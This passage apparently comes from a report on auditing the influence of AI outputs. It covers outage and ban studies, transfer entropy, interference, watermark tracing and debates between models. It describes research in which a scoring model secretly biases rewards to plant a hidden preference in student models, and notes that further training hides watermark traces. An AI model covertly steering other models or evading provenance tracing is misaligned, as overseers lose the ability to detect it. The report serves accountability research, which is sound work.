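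Users can undo the randomisation by asking for another answer. Suppose the recommendations in version 1 of the adviser example are random, but the person asks for a second one whenever the first goes against their leaning. The last recommendation they see then matches their leaning 75% of the time and their choice 70% of the time. Using that recommendation would give an estimate of 0.12 bits of influence, although the person ignores the adviser. The first recommendation matches their choice only 50% of the time, which correctly gives 0 bits. An auditor should therefore use the first answer each person received, in its original wording, even if the person later regenerated or edited it.

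People also choose which model to use. In an example from Jin and Syrgkanis, a reader who likes concise prose picks a model known for it and then rates its summaries highly. Such choices bias comparisons between models, though not comparisons between answers from the same model. To compare two models, Jin and Syrgkanis combine a small experiment, which randomly assigns models and records how people respond to the outputs, with replays that show what each model would have written. The large log of ordinary use only makes the estimates more precise, and their proof doesn't need it.

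In a conversation with several turns, each answer is a separate random draw, and its context includes everything said so far. But the auditor can't treat the whole conversation as one output, because the user's hidden leaning affects every message the user sends between answers. Jin and Syrgkanis restrict their result to single answers for this reason.

Missing context is probably the most serious threat in practice. A chatbot may use a memory of past conversations, the user's location or a document that has since changed. If the log omits something that affects both the answer and the person, it reopens the back-door path. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) had to reconstruct the probabilities behind an AI health coach's decisions by fitting a model to recorded features of the users and their messages. Any errors in that model carry over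 into weights computed from those probabilities. The paper also had to adjust for the fact that only some users left ratings.

### Outages and bans

Outsiders rarely have access to such logs, but sometimes an event removes the system for everyone in one place or at one time. Economists call this a natural experiment if the event had nothing to do with the behaviour under study. The usual calculation is a difference in differences:

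effect = (affected group during − before) − (comparison group during − before)

If Italian programmers' daily output fell from 10 units to 7 during a ban, while output elsewhere fell from 10 to 9, the estimated effect would be −2 units. This estimate assumes that without the ban both groups would have changed by the same amount.

A real case occurred in Italy, where a privacy dispute made ChatGPT inaccessible from 31 March to 28 April 2023. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they reported that Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered.

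The paper that replaced it, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Less experienced Italian users briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced users became less productive on routine tasks. Since the two papers found different effects of the same ban using different samples and outcomes, an auditor shouldn't rely on a single analysis of one ban.

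Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, studied how investors reacted to the same ban. Shares in Italian firms with more exposure to the technology did about 9% worse than shares in less exposed firms. This measures the cost investors expected, which may differ from the actual cost. Another comparison in the paper is closer to what an audit needs, because it looks at financial analysts who covered the same Italian firm but differed in their access to ChatGPT. Analysts based in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts.

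Outages are shorter but happen more often. He (2026), in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, counts 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with US stock market hours. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that trading volume fell significantly during outages, and fell more for firms that had just released news.

An outage can distinguish the two versions of the adviser. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research on how closely investors' trades followed an AI's reading of company news. Small investors' trades began to follow it almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, and the match disappeared during outages, as it would in version 2. The trades of short sellers, who bet on falling prices, followed it before ChatGPT existed, so ChatGPT can't have caused at least that earlier match.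 The researchers suspect that short sellers had their own AI tools.

Outages and bans measure the effect of having the system at all, so they correspond to the with-and-without divergence. They can't show how different answers would have changed behaviour. They also miss influence when people find a substitute or wait an hour. Some outages happen because demand is unusually high, for example on a day of big news, so the auditor should compare each outage with equally busy hours.

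### Synthetic controls and excess words

Sometimes no single country makes a good comparison. A synthetic control combines several, with weights that make the mixture match the affected country before the event:

effect at time t = Y(affected, t) − Σ wⱼ Y(unaffected country j, t)

The weights wⱼ are non-negative and add up to 1. If Italy's figures had always been halfway between those of two neighbours, each neighbour would get a weight of 0.5. To judge whether the result could be due to chance, the auditor repeats the calculation for each unaffected country. If Italy's gap is the largest of 20, the p-value is 1/20.

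Kreitmeir and Raschky applied this method to daily Google searches and to use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. In both, they found signs of a significant rise in attempts to get around the ban. Many Italians may therefore have kept using ChatGPT, which would make the ban's effect smaller than the effect of losing access.

When a system reaches every country at once, its influence has to be estimated by comparison with the past. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) used more than 15 million scientific abstracts from 2010 to 2024. It projected each word's 2021–2022 trend to 2024 and compared the result with the word's actual frequency that year. A word found in 1.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 1.1% in 2022 would have an expected frequency of 1.3% in 2024. If it appeared in 4.3%, the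 excess would be 3 percentage points.

The excess of a word's frequency over its trend gives a lower bound on AI use. If the trend is right, only AI help can explain the extra abstracts that contain the word, so an excess of 3 percentage points means that AI helped to write at least 3% of abstracts. Checking for any of a group of words raises the bound, because different AI-assisted abstracts contain different ones. Kobak and colleagues concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024, and up to 40% in some groups of papers. "Delves" appeared more than 25 times as often as its trend predicted.

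Other events can also change which words scientists use. The pandemic filled abstracts with new words, but they were mostly nouns related to Covid. The excess words of 2024 were mostly verbs and adjectives of style, which a new subject wouldn't explain. The estimate is therefore a convincing measure of how widely AI outputs spread into scientific writing. It doesn't show whether those outputs changed what scientists concluded, and it would also count authors who picked up the words from reading AI-assisted papers.

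### How large the errors are

Without randomness or a natural experiment, an auditor has to adjust for recorded differences between people. Researchers have tested how well this works by running an experiment, estimating the effect again as if there had been no experiment, and comparing the two estimates.

Eckles and Bakshy (2021), in *Bias and High-Dimensional Adjustment in Observational Studies of Peer Effects*, studied how much seeing a friend share a link on Facebook makes people share it themselves. Their experiment, with 220 million observations, randomly hid some of these posts. They then replaced the experiment's control group with 677 million observations of people who, for ordinary reasons, hadn't seen the links. The unadjusted comparison overstated the effect by 320%. Adjusting for common variables such as age and sex barely helped, but adjusting for earlier behaviour closely related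 to the sharing removed 91% of the bias. Adjusting for more than 3,700 measures of past behaviour removed over 97%, and the result was statistically indistinguishable from the experiment's.

Studies of advertising are much less encouraging. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2019), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, compared the same kinds of estimates in 15 Facebook advertising experiments. In half of them, the estimated increase in purchases was wrong by a factor of about three, even after extensive adjustment. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) repeated the test in *Close Enough?* with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 recorded features per user. These are the median increases that each method attributed to the advertisements:

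| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching similar users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning, which predicts both who sees an advertisement and who buys, reduced the error but left it large. The results probably differ from those of the Facebook sharing study because advertising systems select the people they expect to respond, using signals that an analyst may not have. An AI assistant that tailors its answers to each user is closer to the advertising case, unless the auditor has the full context.

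### What this means for transfer entropy

These errors grow when the result is expressed in bits because, for small effects, information flow is roughly proportional to the square of the difference in probabilities. An auditor who overstated that difference by 320% would get a flow about 18 times too large, or still about 1.7 times too large after adjusting for closely related past behaviour. An auditor who found a 24% increase when the true increase was 5% would overstate the flow more than twentyfold.

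Transfer entropy conditions on the target's own past, the kind of information that helped most in Eckles and Bakshy's study. But it usually includes only a few recent choices, and for a new product there may be no relevant past to include. Wieczorek and Roth (2019), in *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification*, first find variables that remove the influence of common causes, then measure the effect with conditional mutual information. Calculating transfer entropy from an ordinary log carries out the second step with no assurance that the first has succeeded. Transfer entropy can also underestimate influence, because it misses the influence of predictable outputs.

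Direct tests of transfer entropy against interventions seem to be rare and limited to simulations. Lizier and Prokopenko's study of a cellular automaton is only a partial test, because they calculated the causal information flow mostly from observed frequencies, without changing any cells, and they knew which variables to condition on. The molecular simulations described earlier did include interventions, and in them transfer entropy gave the wrong duration for an effect.

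No study appears to have computed transfer entropy from a log of people using an AI system and compared it with an experiment on the same people. An operator that stores a second draw for each answer could do this with little extra work, by computing transfer entropy from the ordinary log and causal information flow from the pairs of draws that differ. Both calculations should use the same cases, so that any gap between them comes from the method rather than from differences between users. Without such comparisons, nobody can put a realistic margin of error on a transfer entropy computed from a log, however long the log is.

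## Following an output past its first reader

An AI's output often affects people beyond its first reader. A purchasing manager might order a part on an AI's recommendation, a production planner might design around the part, and the director of another factory might copy the design. Other AI systems may also read the output or train on it. An audit that stops at the manager could miss most of the consequences. But the output's influence becomes harder to detect with every step, even when more is at stake.

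### Information along a chain

Suppose the adviser's recommendation A affects the manager's choice B, and the planner's choice C depends on A only through B. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, sets a limit on what C can reveal about A:

I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B)

To prove it, write the information that A gives about B and C together in two ways:

I(A;B) + I(A;C|B) = I(A;C) + I(A;B|C)

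Once B is known, A adds no information about C, so I(A;C|B) is 0. I(A;C) therefore can't exceed I(A;B). Ay and Polani show that causal information flow equals mutual information along a simple chain, where each variable depends only on the one before it, so this limit applies to influence as well as prediction.

In version 2 of the adviser example, the manager follows the recommendation 82% of the time. Suppose the planner follows the manager's choice at the same rate, the director does the same with the planner's choice, and anyone who doesn't follow takes the opposite option. The planner agrees with the adviser if the manager and the planner both follow or both do the opposite, which has a probability of 0.82² + 0.18² = 70.5%. The last column uses the earlier rule of thumb for sample size, which is rough for numbers this small.

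| Person | Agrees with the recommendation | Effect of reversing it | Flow from the recommendation | Cases needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 82.0% | 64 points | 0.320 bits | 18 |
| Planner | 70.5% | 41 points | 0.125 bits | 46 |
| Director | 63.1% | 26 points | 0.050 bits | 114 |

The effect in percentage points shrinks by about a third at each step, and the flow in bits by about 60%. By the tenth person, reversing the recommendation changes the probability of a given choice by about one percentage point. This effect is about 0.0001 bits, and detecting it would take about 59,000 cases. An experiment on the distant effects of a single output is therefore rarely practical.

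The limit can fail if the output travels by several routes. A director who also reads the adviser's report could reveal more about the recommendation than the manager's choice does. The limit can also fail for anything that depends on many readers. If 100 managers all receive the same recommendation, each manager's choice gives 0.320 bits of information about it, but a supplier who sees all 100 orders can be almost certain what the adviser recommended. If the output has no other route, later events can never contain more information about it than all its readers' choices together.

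### Bits and stakes

Bits measure how well someone could tell from the outcome which output occurred, regardless of whether the outcome matters. If both options are equally likely, a recommendation that settles whether a family eats pizza or pasta carries one bit, and so does one that settles whether a town evacuates before a flood.

The consequences can therefore grow along a chain while the information flow shrinks. Suppose supplier 2's part is faulty and the firm loses €1,000 if the manager buys it. A planner who designs around the part adds a loss of €100,000, and a director who copies the design has to recall products at a cost of €10 million. Recommending supplier 2 instead of supplier 1 raises the expected loss by €640 at the first step, €41,000 at the second and €2.6 million at the third, where the flow is only 0.050 bits.

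An auditor can report such effects beside the bits by choosing a utility u, which gives each outcome y a value in money, injuries or some other unit, and computing

change in expected utility = Σ u(y) [P(y | do(a)) − P(y | do(a′))]

The choice of u is a value judgement, so the auditor should make it before seeing the results and state whose interests u represents. One utility is rarely enough, since supplier 2 loses any sale that supplier 1 gains. If the auditor groups the outcomes into coarser cells, the grave ones need their own cells.

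Bits do limit the expected effect once someone has stated the stakes. For two outputs that occur equally often, Pinsker's inequality, which relates divergences to differences in probability, implies that

change in expected utility ≤ 1.18 × (best − worst) × √bits

When €10 million is at stake, a flow of only 0.0001 bits allows an expected effect of up to €118,000. A provider who reports a low number of bits has therefore shown little without also stating what the outcomes are worth.

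Measuring influence in bits can even rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose an adviser tosses a separate coin for each of 100 managers to decide which of two suppliers to recommend. The flow is 100 × 0.320 = 32 bits, yet each supplier gets about half the orders. If the adviser instead tosses one coin and sends everyone the same recommendation, the flow can't exceed 1 bit, because one coin toss contains only 1 bit of information. But supplier 1 now gets either about 82 orders or about 18, which could decide whether it stays in business. An AI system that gives millions of people the same answer resembles the adviser who tosses one coin.

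### When the holdout hears about the output

The experiments described earlier compare people who received an output with people who didn't, and assume that nobody's outcome depends on what others received. Statisticians call a failure of this assumption "interference."

Suppose an AI recommends pension plan 1 to a random half of a firm's staff and the other half are a holdout. Without any advice, 30% of staff would choose plan 1, and 60% choose it after reading the recommendation. But half of the holdout hear about the recommendation from colleagues, and 50% of them choose plan 1. The rate in the holdout is therefore 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 50% = 40%. The measured difference is 20 points, although giving the recommendation to everyone instead of no one would make a difference of 30. In bits, the divergence falls from 0.067 to 0.029, which is a proportionally larger error.

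Interference can also exaggerate an effect. Suppose 200 people want 100 places on a course, and in an experiment an AI tells half of them when booking opens. If those 100 people get 80 of the places and the others get 20, the two groups' success rates differ by 60 percentage points. But 100 people would get places whether the AI told everyone or no one.

The usual remedy is to randomise whole groups, such as offices or towns, so that people who talk to each other receive the same thing. The cost is a larger sample, because members of a group tend to resemble each other. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the factor by which the sample has to grow:

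design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of people per group, and ICC, the intracluster correlation, measures how similar members of the same group are. With 20 people per group and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95. Detecting an effect of 0.007 bits, which takes about 800 independent people, would then take about 1,560 people in 78 groups. With groups of 100, it would take about 4,760 people. At this ICC, any group, however large, provides less information than 20 independent people, so adding groups helps more than enlarging them.

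If group randomisation reveals a larger effect, the study needs fewer people to detect it. In the pension example, the formulas give a sample of about 170 people in groups of 20, compared with about 200 randomised individually. With only eight or nine groups, though, chance differences between them could easily distort the result.

Few groups are completely separate. *Graph Cluster Randomization* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2013) divides a social network into clusters of closely connected people and randomises the clusters. In simulations reported in *Design and analysis of experiments in networks* (2014), this reduced bias but could make the estimates vary more. Total error usually fell when interference was strong, but randomising individuals was sometimes better when it was weak.

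An auditor can also measure the interference. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a trial of a chatbot for patients, in which doctors might change how they work after meeting patients who had used it. The researchers divided the doctors into exposed and unexposed groups, then gave the chatbot to a random half of the exposed doctors' patients. Comparing the two halves gives the direct effect. The spillover is the difference between the exposed doctors' other patients and the unexposed doctors' patients, since neither group had the chatbot. In the pension example, this design would give a direct effect of 20 points and a spillover of 10.

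Once an output has reached everyone, as when an AI's forecast is on the evening news, no study design can provide a group that shows what would have happened without it. A million viewers still count as one case, because the forecast was a single draw and anything else that happened that evening could explain a change in their behavior. An operator who plans ahead can release a system in different regions on randomly chosen dates, which gives a comparison until the last region has it. After that, the auditor has to rely on a model of what people would otherwise have done.

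### Tracing an output by its randomness

Even without a comparison group, an auditor can sometimes find out where an output went. Ay and Polani compare this with putting dye in a river. The river doesn't normally contain the dye, so wherever it turns up, the water must have carried it there. The equivalent for information is random noise unrelated to anything else in the system. If a distant variable later has mutual information with the noise, information must have flowed to that variable.

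For example, an AI could illustrate its advice with the name of a town picked at random from a list of 1,000. If the same town appears in another firm's report months later, the chance of coincidence is about one in 1,000, or higher if the town is well known.

Ay and Polani also explain that the comparison is limited because amounts of information, unlike amounts of water, don't add up. A little dye shows how much water flows along each route, but injected noise shows that a route exists without directly measuring how much information normally travels along it.

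Some AI companies now put such a tracer in most of what their systems write. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose between words that would work equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey". With a watermark, the choice depends instead on a secret key and the last few words (Anthropic, *How Claude's text watermark works*, 2026). Readers can't see the difference, but anyone with the key can check whether a text contains more of the favoured words than chance would produce. Anthropic introduced its watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act, and only selected organisations can use its detector so far.

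The watermark can survive in other AI systems. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on text that another model had written. They then ran watermarked text through the trained model and counted how often it predicted a next word that the key favoured. Even when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark, the probability of getting such a result by chance was less than 1 in 100,000. This test needs access to the model itself. It also needs a safeguard because, as *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) points out, a model that never saw the watermarked text but writes like the model that produced it will also predict the favoured words more often than chance.

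In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) test whether a suspect model learned from watermarked text by comparing the real watermark key with 999 decoy keys. The test needs only text written by the suspect model. It measures how training on that text would change a small reference model, and whether the change is more like the effect of text watermarked with the real key than that of text watermarked with the decoys. The real key is secret and chosen at random, as treatments are in a randomized experiment, so the suspect's text can depend on it only if the suspect learned from watermarked text.

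With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test identified 79% of 1,200 trained models when the watermark depended on one preceding word, and 45% when it depended on three. An older test that also used only the suspect model's text identified 29% and 1.3%, respectively. But in the three-word version, the new test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training text carried the watermark.

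Further training can also hide the trace. After some of the models had trained on unmarked reasoning text, Chang and colleagues' test flagged only 1% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%, even with the one-word watermark. A test with access to the models' weights and the original training text still identified 82%. Failing to find a trace therefore doesn't show that a model never learned from the AI's outputs.

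A trace can pass between models even without any text, because small biases in scores can add up to a large change in behaviour. In *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a student model wrote all its own answers and received only a score for each from another model. The scoring model secretly added or subtracted 5% of the scale depending on some harmless feature, such as the style of quotation marks. After training, the students showed the favoured feature more often in every test, by between 6 and 65 percentage points, while their accuracy hardly changed.

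A trace is good evidence that an output reached some later text or model, but it doesn't measure influence. Anthropic warns in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* that its watermark can appear in text that Claude only translated or proofread. Someone might paste an AI's summary into a report and ignore its advice, which leaves a strong trace even though the advice didn't affect the decision. Advice can also affect a decision without leaving a trace if someone follows it and describes it in their own words.

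The same is true of AI systems. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on a larger one's worked solutions to mathematics problems. Its accuracy on a separate test rose by 11 to 15 percentage points when the solutions carried one of three kinds of watermark, and by 11 points when they carried none. The unmarked solutions influenced the model about as much but left no watermark signal for a detector to find.

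### What happens when AI systems read each other

When several AI systems exchange answers, each reads replies that its own earlier outputs helped to shape, so influence runs in loops rather than along a chain. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, intervened on the messages to test whether an auditor could tell who influenced whom from the full transcript, which is usually available.

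Batra and colleagues had three copies of a language model answer each of 2,400 questions separately, then read each other's answers and revise their own for three rounds. In a control condition called reflection, the copies had the same questions and number of rounds but never saw each other's messages. The difference between the two conditions isolates the effect of communication from that of thinking again. The researchers repeated the experiment with three models, Qwen, Llama and Gemma. All three are small by current standards, so the sizes of the effects may not apply to the strongest systems.

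In a transcript, a model reads the others' messages, writes out some reasoning and then changes its answer. The reasoning looks like the cause. To check, the researchers stopped the models before they had written any reasoning and forced them to answer at once. The table shows how often this forced answer already matched the new answer that the model went on to give:

| Model | After reading others' messages | Reflection |
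|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma | 48.5% | 12.6% |

So about half or more of the changes in the debates were already settled when the model finished reading, and the reasoning that followed often justified the change more than it caused it. The two columns partly cover different questions, but the gap remained when Batra and colleagues compared changes on the same question. It was 41 points for Qwen, 36 for Gemma and 16 for Llama.

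The researchers also deleted parts of the messages to see which part had the effect. With Qwen, a bare answer multiplied the odds of switching to that answer by about 1.8, compared with no message. The reasoning without the stated answer multiplied them by 3.7, and the full message by 7. Labelling another copy's text as the model's own earlier opinion also multiplied the odds, by between 2 and 4 in the three models. A transcript can't show this labelling effect, because each message in it has only one label.

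Semantic transfer entropy estimates influence by blocking a model's attention to messages. In another of their tests, blocking all attention to the others' messages removed the messages' whole effect in Llama and Gemma but only 80% of it in Qwen, because most of Qwen's layers carry information forward in another way. An auditor who uses attention blocking should therefore choose a model in which attention is the only route for information from the messages.

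Communication changed the groups' errors more consistently than their accuracy. Compared with a simple vote on the first answers, debate raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen and Gemma and by a statistically insignificant 0.5 points for Llama. But all three copies agreed on a wrong answer more often in debate than in reflection, by 3.1 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama.

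The control condition is essential here, because copies of one model make many of the same mistakes without talking to each other. To separate the two sources of agreement, Batra and colleagues calculate how many independent voters a group is worth:

effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between whether one copy is right and whether another is. Three copies count as three voters if their errors are unrelated, but as one if they are always right or wrong together. On questions where the copies disagreed at first, they counted as 1.7 to 2.1 voters after twelve rounds of reflection and 1.02 to 1.07 after twelve rounds of debate. A debate transcript that ends with three matching answers therefore contains little more evidence than a single answer.

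In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) used a different baseline. They had pairs of models debate for 20 turns and compared each model's messages with those it wrote when debating a copy of itself. This measures the effect of having a different partner, whereas reflection measures the effect of having any partner. Some models changed much more than others. For example, GPT-4.1 nano shifted easily towards its partners' style, while Claude Haiku's partners shifted towards Haiku's.

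The effect on errors also depends on what people do with the answers. Suppose a company lets three copies of Qwen act without human review whenever they agree. If its questions resembled those in the experiment, letting the copies talk would raise the share of questions on which they act wrongly from 6.6% to 9.8%. The company would make about 50% more mistakes, even though the flow from the decision to let them talk is only 0.002 bits.
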